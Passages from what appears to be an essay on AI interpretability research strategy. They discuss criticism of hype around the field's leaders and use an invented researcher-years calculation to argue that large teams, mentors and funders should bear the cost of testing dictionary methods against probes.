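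Hendrycks blames this partly on a "genius worship culture" around Olah. He and Hiscott wrote that the attention interpretability receives should depend more on its track record than on the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders. He offers no measurements, and ordinary scientific excitement would have had much the same effect. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and in a field that young, a few respected people can easily influence what everyone else tries.

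A test also benefits everyone, but one team has to do the work. In the invented example, the reliable test takes three researcher-years and, before subtracting that time, gains 0.38 researcher-years for every researcher-year in the programme. Two trainees who plan to spend four months on a dictionary would gain only about a quarter of a researcher-year from it, so they can reasonably rely on the field's opinion. A company doing a fifth of the programme's work would gain 7.6 researcher-years and should run the test even if nobody else contributes.

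This puts most of the responsibility on the large teams, and on mentors and funders whose choices affected many small projects. In the December 2023 debate, Nanda hoped to leave with concrete projects for his "new army of MATS scholars". A mentor in that position could have asked two or three scholars to compare dictionaries with probes while the rest explored.
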